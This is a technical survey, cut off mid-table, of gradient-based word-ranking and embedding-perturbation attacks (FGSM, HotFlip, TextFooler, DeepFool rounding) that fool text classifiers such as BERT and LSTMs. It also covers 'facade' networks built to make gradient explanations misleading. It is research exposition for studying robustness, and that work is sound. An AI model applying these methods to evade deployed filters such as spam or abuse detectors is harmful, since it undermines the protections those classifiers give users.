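# Gradient-based word importance in white-box attacks on text classifiers

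## Text classifiers, word embeddings and white-box attacks

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort product reviews into positive and negative or flag abusive comments. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier changes its label while a human reader would not. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an altered spam message, which has to get past the filter and still deliver its advertisement.

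An attacker building such a text must choose which words to change and what to replace them with. If the attacker can see the classifier's internal numbers, they can compute a gradient, which estimates how strongly the output depends on each word. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups built attacks that use this gradient in different ways.

### From a review to a probability

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a small, simple film-review classifier. One of the reviews was "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night."

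The classifier first looks up each word in a numbered dictionary of 10,000 common words, with a single entry shared by all other words. Each entry's number points to an embedding, the vector the classifier uses to represent the word. Each embedding has 128 coordinates, so the ten-word review becomes a table of 1,280 numbers. The network turns this table into probabilities for "negative" and "positive", which add up to one, and the label is the class with the higher probability. The classifier correctly labelled 78.21% of the reviews it had not seen in training.

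The loss measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers of this kind it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

$$J = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

Suppose this review is negative and the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 0.11. If an altered version of the review lowers that probability to 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.30. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the text to raise the loss.

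Three designs of network recur in this literature.

- **Convolutional.** A convolutional network slides a set of filters along the text, and each filter computes a score for every run of a few neighbouring words (three at a time in the version that Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, attacked). It keeps only the highest score from each filter and passes those scores to a final layer, which computes the classes.
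- **Recurrent.** A recurrent network processes the words in order and carries a running state from each word to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the usual recurrent design in these studies, and it adds a memory cell whose contents the network can keep or discard along the way.
- **Transformer.** A transformer, the design behind BERT and most current language models, computes the representation of each word from all the words of the text at once, with weights that depend on the words themselves. Transformers often split a word into pieces with an embedding each, so a score for the whole word has to combine the pieces; Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, take the average.

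### The gradient, and who can compute it

The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding is a list of rates, one per coordinate. If the rate for some coordinate is 0.5, then raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. For a small change $\delta$ to the embedding $v_i$ of the $i$-th word,

$$J(v_i + \delta) \approx J(v_i) + \nabla_{v_i} J \cdot \delta .$$

The approximation is good only near the starting point, and swapping one word for another often moves the input far from it. But gradients take little compute. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the network, and in training it computes the rate for every parameter. An attacker can use the same procedure to compute the rates for the input, and one backward pass gives all 1,280 for the review above. Some attacks differentiate the probability of a class, or the raw score behind it, instead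 of the loss.

Gradient-based word importance requires white-box access, which *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) defines as complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the labels or confidence scores the model returns. Users of commercial services have this kind of access, often with a cap on free use.

White-box access is a strong assumption. Papernot and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to learn a model's parameters without some access to the system that hosts it. White-box attacks are still worth studying because they come closer to showing a classifier's worst case, which its owner wants to know, and because adversarial examples often transfer to other models. Li and colleagues built texts against their own classifiers and found that the same texts also fooled several online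 services.

### Why the image method fails on text

Attacks on text borrowed their starting point from images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel, keeps only its sign, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

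$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, they changed an image network's label for a photograph of a panda, though the two pictures look the same to a person. They attribute this to many small shifts adding up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input moves by at most $\epsilon$. On handwritten digits, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The method takes a single step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change.

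A pixel can take any value in its range, but almost no points in a word-embedding space correspond to words. The film-review classifier has about 10,000 embeddings in a 128-dimensional space, so adding $\epsilon$ times a sign vector to the embedding of "rent" will almost certainly produce a point that corresponds to no word. Samanta and Mehta (2017) identified this difficulty in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, and *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) gives it as the reason methods that perturb inputs this way cannot work on text directly.

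Liang and colleagues tried the method anyway on a character-level classifier, which correctly classified a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle as means of transportation. The classifier labeled the altered text "Company", but stray letters had replaced the spaces and made the text unreadable. Changing only the characters with the largest gradients left more of the text intact but still caused visible errors, such as "purboce" for "purpose".

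*On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) still applies the fast gradient sign step to the vectors and trains a decoder to turn the shifted vectors back into text.

A second problem, which even a perfect decoder would not solve, is that people notice a changed word but not a pixel that is slightly too bright (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*). Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the classifier is right to change its label.

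### How large the search is

If noise will not do, the attacker has to choose among real words. Yoo and colleagues count the possibilities for a text of $W$ words with $T$ permitted replacements each. Every position has $T + 1$ options, since the original word may also stay, and one of the combinations is the unaltered text. That leaves

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

altered texts. For a review of 20 words with 10 replacements each, this is $11^{20} - 1$, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. A computer that tested a million texts a second would need some 21 million years. A limit on the number of changes helps less than one might expect: if the attacker may alter at most four of the 20 words, about 50 million texts remain.

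Attackers therefore use greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step but may miss the best overall answer. In the example, it tests 200 texts in the first round, 190 in the second, and at most 2,100 in all. Ranking the words by importance first and changing them in that order reduces this to at most 200 tests, plus the computation needed for the ranking. The ranking can be computed from the gradient, which takes a single backward pass.

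### The parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, splits every attack into four parts. In one example that illustrates all four, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a comment on an actor's performance causes a BERT classifier to label the comment negative.

The **goal** is the label change the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that the two goals are the same when there are only two classes.

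The **candidate set** contains the replacements that the attack allows for a word or sentence, here the synonyms of "perfect". It may come from a thesaurus, a list of common typing errors, a language model's predictions or the neighbouring points in the embedding space. Neighbouring points are risky because embeddings put words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do. For example, Li and colleagues found "better" listed as the nearest neighbour of "worst".

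**Constraints** rule out candidates that change the meaning or that a reader would notice. Typical constraints require the same part of speech, a minimum similarity to the original or a maximum number of changed words.

The **search** determines which combinations of replacements to test and in what order. A gradient can rank the words during the search or propose replacements before it. The attack *TextGrad* (2022) uses the gradient to choose positions and replacements together.

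Constraints on word changes can matter more than the search method. Papernot and colleagues had no constraints that protected the meaning, and their attack fooled the classifier on all 2,000 of its training reviews. But it turned the review quoted above into one that begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which is not ordinary English. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) required each replacement word to have an embedding close to the original's and the same part of speech, and did not change function words. Under these constraints, it found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words against a convolutional classifier of film reviews, 2% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

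Those two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Yoo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same greedy search on the same BERT classifier of Yelp reviews and varying only the candidate sets and constraints. The search succeeded on 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of the texts, depending on the combination used.

### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label the attack changes. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so it is also lowered by mistakes the classifier makes without any attack. In one test by Morris and colleagues, a synonym-swapping attack called TextFooler reduced an LSTM classifier's accuracy from 77.30% to 2.23%. If the attacker targets only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly, the success rate is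 about 97%.

Papers also report the share of words an attack changes. Papernot and colleagues changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. As a proxy for running time, papers report the number of queries, meaning how many times the attacker runs the classifier on a text.

Word Mover's Distance measures how far the altered text has drifted from the original. It is the least total distance that one text's word embeddings must travel to match the other's:

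$$\mathrm{WMD} = \min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, \lVert v_i - v'_j \rVert ,$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the amount of word $i$ in the first text that moves to word $j$ in the second, and each text's words share a total weight of one. If the attacker swaps one word in a text of $n$ words, the distance is simply the gap between the two embeddings divided by $n$. The measure takes no account of word order. It also inherits the trouble with opposites, so a small distance is no guarantee that the meaning survived.

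Lei and colleagues describe their limit as a maximum distance, but their reported value of 0.75 is a similarity score, where 1 means identical.

### Early attacks, 2016 to 2019

- **April 2016:** Papernot and colleagues use the sign of the gradient to pick a replacement from the dictionary, and do not rank the words of the review.
- **April 2017:** Liang and colleagues use the size of the gradient to locate influential phrases, which they then insert, misspell or remove.
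- **July 2017:** Samanta and Mehta use the gradient of the loss to approximate each word's contribution to the label, and change words in that order.
- **December 2017:** Ebrahimi and colleagues use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap of characters or words would raise the loss.
- **January 2018:** Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, use the gradient to move the embeddings themselves and then round to the nearest words; they withdrew the paper after two days because it lacked "some crucial details", and said they would resubmit a full version.
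- **December 2018, presented February 2019:** Li and colleagues rank words by the derivative of the predicted class's confidence.
- **December 2018, revised April 2019:** Lei and colleagues use the length of the gradient vector at each embedding to pick the words that a greedy search will replace, after a first round of sentence paraphrase that uses no gradient.

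## How a gradient scores the importance of a word

The attacks listed above all compute a gradient but use it differently, and two of them can rank the words of the same review in opposite orders. The differences are easiest to understand by starting from the approximation that all the scores share.

### One term per word

Suppose an attacker replaces some words of a text, so that the embedding $v_i$ of the $i$-th word shifts by $\delta_i$ (zero for any word that stays). Let $g_i = \nabla_{v_i} J$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The linear approximation given earlier for one word then extends to the whole text, as a first-order Taylor expansion:

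$$J(v+\delta) = J(v) + \sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i + O(\lVert \delta \rVert^2).$$

Gradient-based scores drop the last term, which covers everything that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the shift. The remaining sum has one term per word, so the attacker can consider each word separately. Lei and colleagues show that finding the best set of at most $m$ replacements is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical time. They also show that an attacker who uses the linear estimate in place of the classifier only has to find the best replacement for each word and choose the $m$ words with the largest gains.

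The term $g_i \cdot \delta_i$ is the predicted gain, the rise in loss that the attacker expects from one particular replacement. The attacker usually ranks the words before choosing replacements, so $\delta_i$ is still unknown and the score has to come from $g_i$ alone. The usual score is the norm $\lVert g_i \rVert_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift of length $r$ has a predicted gain of at most $r \lVert g_i \rVert_2$, which it reaches only if it points along the gradient. The norm is therefore the largest predicted gain per unit of shift length over all directions, including those in which no word lies.

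### Scores from the size of the gradient

Lei and colleagues use this length directly. Their score for the $i$-th word is

$$p_i = \lVert \nabla_{v_i} C_y \rVert_2 ,$$

where $C_y$ is the probability of the label the attacker wants, and each round of their attack works on the five words with the highest scores. They take the idea from the Gauss–Southwell rule in continuous optimisation, which updates the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient and is provably faster than updating coordinates at random. The analogy is loose. A continuous optimiser can move any distance along the steepest coordinate, while their attacker has at most 15 replacements for each word and has to accept the shifts that come with them.

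Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, add up the absolute values of the coordinates instead:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{v_i} J \rVert_1 .$$

This L1 norm gives the largest possible first-order change, up to a constant factor, when each coordinate may move by at most a fixed amount, as in the fast gradient sign method for images. It ranks gradients that are spread over many coordinates higher than the L2 norm does. For example, gradients of $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ score 4 and 3 under the L1 norm, but 2.83 and 3 under the L2 norm.

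When a transformer splits a word into pieces, Yoo and Qi average the scores of the pieces. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which ranks words to detect adversarial examples, sums the L2 norms of the pieces. Summing favours words with many pieces. For example, a word split into three pieces with a norm of 1 each outranks an unsplit word with a norm of 2, while averaging reverses the order.

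### Deletion, and the gradient as a shortcut to it

Samanta and Mehta start from deletion ranking. If removing word $w_k$ from a text $s$ leaves the label $y$ in place, the word's contribution is the drop in probability,

$$C(w_k, y) = p(y \mid s) - p(y \mid s \setminus w_k).$$

If removing the word flips the label to $y'$, the score is instead the sum of the two probabilities, $p(y \mid s) + p(y' \mid s \setminus w_k)$. With two classes, this sum is at least 1, while the difference used when the label stays the same is at most 0.5, so any word whose removal flips the label ranks above all words whose removal does not.

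Computing this for every word of a long text is slow, and they replace it with

$$C(w_k, y) \approx -\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_k} ,$$

where $x_k$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text. Their classifier's features are word counts, so the gradient already has one number per word and needs no norm. Deleting one occurrence lowers $x_k$ by one, and the linear estimate of the resulting rise in loss is exactly $-\partial J / \partial x_k$. The score is thus a prediction of what deletion would do.

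The score also keeps its sign, which a norm discards. It is positive for a word that supports the current label and negative for a word that counts against it. Deleting "boring" from a review that the classifier labels positive doesn't help an attacker, yet a norm may rank "boring" near the top. The survey by Roth and colleagues lists this method among those that rank words by the L2 norm of the gradient, but the formula contains neither a norm nor an embedding. The method's weakness is that it gives every occurrence of a word the same score, because a count doesn't record position.

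For classifiers that work on embeddings, the closest equivalent multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, use the version

$$a_i = \frac{\lvert g_i \cdot v_i \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert g_j \cdot v_j \rvert} .$$

Replacing the word's embedding with the zero vector shifts it by $-v_i$, so the numerator is the size of the predicted change when the word is blanked out. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) points out that the product discards the part of the gradient orthogonal to the embedding. That part can matter to an attacker because a synonym's embedding seldom lies on the straight line between the original word's embedding and the origin.

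Deletion ranking needs no gradient or linear estimate, but the attacker must run the classifier once on the full text and once more for each word, which takes 201 forward passes for a 200-word review. A gradient ranking takes one forward and one backward pass. When Yoo and Qi attacked a BERT classifier with 1,000 film reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds with its usual deletion ranking and 8,760 seconds with a gradient ranking. The time only about halved because the attack still has to test replacements and check their similarity to the original. Yoo and Qi's own attack took 5,988 seconds, partly because it used a faster similarity model.

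Deleting a word shows the exact effect of removing it, but most attackers intend to replace it. Deletion also leaves a broken sentence, unlike those in the training data. Roth and colleagues describe variants that put a neutral token in the word's place, such as a mask or the unknown-word symbol.

### HotFlip and the direction of a replacement

An attacker who already has a candidate set does not need a best case over all directions, because the predicted gain of each replacement is available. HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, works this way. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing character $a$ to $b$ removes the 1 at $a$ and puts a 1 at $b$, so the estimated change in loss is

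$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}} .$$

The same formula works for words. A word's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so by the chain rule the estimate equals the predicted gain, $g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a)$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the old and new words. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the gain for every swap at every position. Testing every character swap directly in a 200-character text, with an alphabet of 70, would take 13,800 runs of the model.

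Ebrahimi and colleagues also treat an insertion or deletion as a chain of swaps, because it shifts every later character in the word by one place. They divide the estimate for a chain of $N$ swaps by $\sqrt{2N}$, because longer chains produce larger vectors.

The main experiments with HotFlip attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. In one story about a township's birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). HotFlip could change at most 10% of a text's characters. It chose the changes with a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions (ten here), while a greedy search keeps one. It produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. Greedy search succeeded less often, particularly when the attacker wanted high confidence. The changes lowered the median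 accuracy of human readers only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

The 41 word-level examples that HotFlip found show that the direction of a replacement matters. In several very negative reviews, the attack replaced a mildly positive word with a strongly positive one, such as "good" with "terrific" or "nice" with "wonderful". This hardly changed the review's meaning, but it moved the embedding in the direction of the gradient. Replacing "wonderful" with "nice" would move it the opposite way, a difference that the gradient's norm at that position does not capture.

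Papernot and colleagues had used direction earlier, in a cruder form. Their attack takes a word $i$ of the review, without specifying how to choose it, and looks for the dictionary word $z$ that minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{sign}(v_i - z) - \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{v_i} f_y) \rVert ,$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's output for the current label. The chosen word lies, coordinate by coordinate, on the side where that output should fall. Later descriptions tend to treat this as a dot product, but it counts matching signs and ignores sizes. Suppose the gradient of the loss is $(3,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$. A shift of $(-0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$ matches two of the three signs and has a predicted gain of $-1.46$, while a shift of $(0.5,\ -0.1,\ -0.1)$ matches only one and has a predicted gain of $1.48$. Sign matching selects the harmful shift.

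### A worked example

In a two-dimensional embedding space, let words A and B each have a single permitted synonym.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shift to the synonym | (0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 3 | 1.41 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Predicted gain | 0 | 1.0 |

Both norms rank A first. But A's synonym moves the embedding only along the second coordinate, where the loss is flat, so the predicted gain is $3 \times 0 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0$. For B it is $1 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4 = 1.0$, close to the most that a shift of that length could achieve. The output is still more sensitive at A, where a synonym with a shift of $(0.5, 0)$ would gain 1.5, but the attacker has no such synonym.

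How much this matters depends on the candidate set. The norm is a reasonable guide when there are many varied candidates, because at least one is likely to point roughly the right way, but it can easily mislead when there are only two or three close synonyms. The predicted gain takes little more computation. For 20 words with 10 replacements each, it needs 200 dot products and no further runs of the classifier. Roth and colleagues prefer the dot product to cosine similarity because the length of the shift matters as well as its direction. They also describe a hybrid in which the attacker uses the predicted gains to draw up a shortlist, then runs the classifier on each entry to find the real change in loss.

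Another weakness of the norm is that it depends on the scale of the embedding space. If we multiply the first coordinate of every embedding by 4 and divide by 4 every weight the network applies to that coordinate, the classifier's output stays the same for every text. But the gradients become $(0.75, 0)$ for A and $(0.25, 1)$ for B, with L2 norms of 0.75 and 1.03, so B now ranks first. The predicted gains are still 0 and 1.0, because the first coordinate of each shift is multiplied by 4 while that of the gradient is divided by 4.

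*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines this kind of dependence for gradients with respect to a network's parameters. It cites a related result on inputs by Kindermans and colleagues (2019), who found that some saliency methods produce different results after a constant shift of the input that leaves the output unchanged. The product of gradient and embedding has this defect. If we add a constant vector $c$ to every embedding and correct for it inside the network, the product changes by $g_i \cdot c$, while the norm and the predicted gain stay the same.

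### Probability, loss or raw score

An attack that differentiates the probability of a class ranks the words of a text exactly as one that differentiates the loss. Since $J = -\ln p_y$,

$$\nabla J = -\frac{1}{p_y} \nabla p_y ,$$

and the factor $1/p_y$ is the same for every word. The norms all grow by the same proportion. The signed scores do too, once the attacker allows for the fact that a rise in loss is a fall in probability.

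Raw scores are different. A classifier's last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. With two classes, whose logits are $z_y$ and $z_o$, the probability depends only on the difference between them, and

$$\nabla J = -(1 - p_y)\, \nabla (z_y - z_o).$$

Suppose a small shift at word A raises both logits at a rate of 2, while a shift at word B raises $z_y$ at a rate of 1 and lowers $z_o$ at the same rate. The gradient of $z_y$ alone ranks A first. But the shift at A leaves the difference $z_y - z_o$ unchanged, so the gradients of the probability and the loss rank B first.

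Papernot and colleagues differentiate the logits because the computation is more stable. They add that the results are the same because the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. This means the predicted label is the same, but the gradient generally is not. Differentiating the logit difference $z_y - z_o$ would keep the stability and, with two classes, rank the words in the same order as the loss gradient does.

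The factor $1 - p_y$ in the formula shrinks the scores as the classifier becomes more confident, an effect called saturation. The factor is 0.4 at $p_y = 0.6$ and 0.0001 at $p_y = 0.9999$, so the same slopes in the logits give scores 4,000 times smaller. Saturation shrinks every word's score in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their order, at least until $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the difference away. It does make comparisons with a fixed threshold unreliable. Samanta and Mehta delete an adverb only if its contribution is "considerably high", and a cut-off that suits a review classified with low confidence may exclude every adverb in one classified with high confidence.

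Saturation inside the network is more harmful. If a hidden unit is close to its maximum, the gradient shrinks only for the words that act through that unit. Those may be the words that drove it to its maximum, so they can drop in the ranking.

### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The embeddings of synonyms are often too far apart for a linear estimate to be accurate. HotFlip's word-level version accepts only replacements whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 are still 63% of that length apart. Lei and colleagues attribute the poor results of attacks that rely on the linear estimate alone to both this distance and the ReLU, a common unit that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU with an input of 0.2 has a slope of 1, so the estimate predicts that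 lowering the input by 1 will lower the output by 1, but the output falls by only 0.2, to zero. If the input is $-0.2$, the slope is 0 and the estimate predicts no effect from raising the input by 1, but the output rises to 0.8.

Convolutional classifiers have a further blind spot, because they keep only each filter's highest score. If $c_{ij}$ is the score of filter $j$ for the $i$-th window of words, the network keeps

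$$\hat{c}_j = \max_i c_{ij} .$$

A small change to a losing window does not affect the maximum, so a word outside every filter's winning window has a gradient of exactly zero, regardless of its meaning. With 100 filters that each cover three words, at most 300 words can have a nonzero score, and usually far fewer do because the winning windows overlap.

A gradient of zero often understates how much an attacker can gain by replacing a word. Suppose a filter's best window scores 2.0 and another scores 1.9. A replacement that adds 0.3 to the weaker window raises the maximum by 0.2, but the gradient predicts no change. For words in the best window, the gradient can overestimate the effect. If that window's score drops from 2.0 to zero, the linear estimate predicts that the maximum will fall by 2.0, but it falls by only 0.1 because the other window still scores 1.9. Deletion ranking largely avoids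 this overestimate because it runs the network without the word. It is no better at identifying useful words in the weaker windows, since deleting one of them usually doesn't change the maximum either.

Words also affect each other. Roth and colleagues note that a gradient score assumes every other word stays fixed, and the phrase "not bad" shows why that matters. Let $n$ and $b$ be 1 if "not" and "bad" are present and 0 if they are absent, and let a toy classifier's score for "positive" be

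$$s = -2b + 3nb .$$

"Bad" alone scores $-2$, "not" alone scores 0, and "not bad" scores 1. With both words present, the slope is 1 for "bad" and 3 for "not". Each slope equals the fall in score if the attacker removes only that word. If the attacker removes both, the slopes predict a fall of 4, but the score falls by only 1, from 1 to 0.

An attacker can limit this error by computing the gradient again after each change. HotFlip scores a sequence of $n$ changes by adding up their estimated effects,

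$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial J(x_{k-1})}{\partial c_k} ,$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th change and $x_{k-1}$ is the text just before the attacker makes it. Lei and colleagues recompute their scores in every round and run the classifier on combinations of replacements for the five selected words, so they measure the interactions among those five directly. Samanta and Mehta rank the words once, at the start, as do Yoo and Qi. This is cheaper, but the ranking goes out of date as the text changes.

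### Whether gradient scores are faithful

Researchers who try to explain classifiers call these same scores saliency scores, and they call a score faithful if it reflects what the model relies on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns part of this definition into a test of whether the scores predict, within some tolerance, the effect of changing the input. It concludes that gradient methods fail the test because they measure sensitivity to tiny shifts, while people make larger changes. The same problem arises when an attack replaces a word with a distant synonym.

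Recent experiments give conflicting evidence about how serious the failure is. *Pando* (2026) tested whether interpretability methods helped to predict the behaviour of 720 fine-tuned models. Gradient-based attribution was the only class of white-box methods that consistently helped. The others did not reliably beat a baseline that used only samples of the model's behaviour.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, obtained much less favourable results by comparing the scores with chance. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method scored highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. Across seven language models, four tasks and two scoring methods (gradients and attention weights), the selected tokens did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations. Most of those 18 used gradient scores, which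 often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. In a short review that called a film "gorgeous" and "seductive", the gradient method selected "a" and "movie".

The results varied widely between settings. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, gradient scores beat 97.2% of the random sets for Llama 3.1 but only 29.5% for GPT-2. GPT-2's figure ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on how its prompt was worded. Text length also seems to matter. On a BERT classifier, the gradient ranked last of four methods for single sentences from film reviews and first for full-length reviews.

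That test gives an attacker only indirect evidence. Basu and Chakraborty asked whether the top-ranked words alone are enough to keep a prediction, whereas an attacker changes those words and keeps all the others. A poor ranking also does less harm to an attacker than to someone who wants an explanation, since the attacker can run the classifier after each change and move on if it had no effect.

A model's developer can also make the gradients misleading on purpose. Wang and colleagues trained a small "facade" network to give nearly equal scores to all classes while having steep gradients at words of their choice. They added its output to that of a normal BERT classifier, so the label still depends on the original classifier but the gradient comes mostly from the facade. This is possible because a function can have a steep slope even if its value barely changes. For example, $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$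 never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

On film-review sentences, the combined model gave the same label as the original 99% of the time. The word with the highest gradient score was a stop word, such as "the" or "of", in 13.9% of the sentences before the change and 97.2% after it. The same method worked on an LSTM. It also misled a version of HotFlip that replaces the word with the largest gradient norm. When the facade gave the first word of each sentence a large gradient, the attack typically wasted one change on that word. One replacement had been enough for 31.7% of the sentences, and now a similar share needed two. The stop-word facade hindered the attack more, because the attack replaced the stop words before it reached any important word.

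Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients at several points between a zero embedding and the real one, resisted the manipulation much better. It put a stop word first in 10.0% of the sentences both before and after the manipulation. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure rose to 46.7%. Integrated Gradients took ten steps in their experiments, so it needed about ten times the computation of a single gradient. A facade doesn't affect methods that run the model without differentiating it, so an attacker who suspects one can use deletion ranking instead.

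## Changing embeddings and rounding back to words

An attacker can also use the gradient without ranking words. In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong and colleagues treat the table of embeddings as if it were an image. They add noise to every vector at once, then replace each shifted vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. A word changes only if the noise moves its vector closer to another word's embedding than to its original one.

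### Three ways to add the noise

Gong and colleagues used a version of GloVe, a public set of pre-trained embeddings, that covers about 2.2 million words with 300 coordinates each. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, and they generated the noise with three attacks developed for images.

The first, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), adds $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ to the $i$-th embedding, where $g_i$ is again the gradient of the loss. The second, FGVM, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so $\delta_i = \epsilon\, g_i$.

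The third, DeepFool, looks for the shortest shift that takes the input across the boundary between two classes. Suppose a score $f(v)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. The linear estimate of the shortest shift is then

$$\delta = -\frac{f(v)}{\lVert \nabla f(v) \rVert^2}\, \nabla f(v).$$

DeepFool repeats this step because the estimate is rarely exact. On images, it then multiplies the shift by about 1.02 to push it across the boundary. Gong and colleagues tried factors from 20 to 50 for text, because rounding to the nearest word undoes small shifts.

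FGSM does not necessarily give the most noise to the words most important to the prediction, although they justify the approach partly by claiming that it does. The method moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by exactly $\epsilon$, so a word whose 300 coordinates all have non-zero gradients receives noise of length $\epsilon\sqrt{300}$, or about 6.9 at $\epsilon = 0.40$, regardless of the gradient's size. Only a word with a gradient of exactly zero, such as one outside every filter's winning window, receives no noise.

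FGVM fits the claim because its noise on word $i$ has length $\epsilon \lVert g_i \rVert_2$, which grows with the same norm that Lei and colleagues use to rank words. A DeepFool step also follows a gradient and divides its noise among words in proportion to the gradient's size at each one.

### How rounding picks a word

Let $v$ be a word's embedding, $\delta$ its noise and $w$ the embedding of another word. The shifted vector is closer to $w$ than to $v$ if $\lVert v + \delta - w \rVert^2 < \lVert \delta \rVert^2$, which simplifies to

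$$\delta \cdot (w - v) > \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert w - v \rVert^2 .$$

The part of the noise that points towards $w$ must therefore cover more than half the distance. Suppose $w$ is 4 units away and the cosine between the noise and the direction of $w$ is 0.3. FGSM noise with $\epsilon = 0.40$ covers $6.9 \times 0.3 \approx 2.1$ units in that direction, enough to change the word. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ it covers only 1.3, so the word stays the same.

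Under FGSM, then, the words that change are those with a close neighbour in roughly the direction of the noise, and these are not necessarily the important words.

For FGVM, expanding the same squared distance shows that the nearest word to $v + \epsilon g$ is the one that maximises

$$g \cdot (w - v) - \frac{\lVert w - v \rVert^2}{2\epsilon} .$$

The first term is HotFlip's predicted gain, and the second is a distance penalty that shrinks as $\epsilon$ grows. Rounding thus amounts to a HotFlip search through all 2.2 million words at every position, with a preference for near neighbours. However, HotFlip compares positions and makes the most promising changes first, while rounding makes every change with a positive score at once, even if a single change would have flipped the label.

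The distances between word embeddings are large compared with the noise that researchers usually consider. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small BERT model, to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median was 0.106 and the minimum 0.030. By this measure, noise can bring a token's vector closer to another token only if it exceeds half the distance between them, or 0.053 for the median token. The paper's noise limits were 0.001 to 0.002, so it presents its guarantees as covering continuous noise, not word substitutions.

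### Accuracy before and after rounding

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews from IMDB and on two sets of Reuters newswires. One set covers two topics, company acquisitions and earnings, and the other covers five: crude oil, grain, interest rates, foreign exchange and trade. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for the weakest and strongest noise of each kind, first on the shifted embeddings and then on the rounded text.

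| Noise | Film reviews | Newswires, two topics | Newswires, five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87 | 98.54 | 87.01 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 12.13 → 67.70 | 1.46 → 96.80 | 11.28 → 84.62 |
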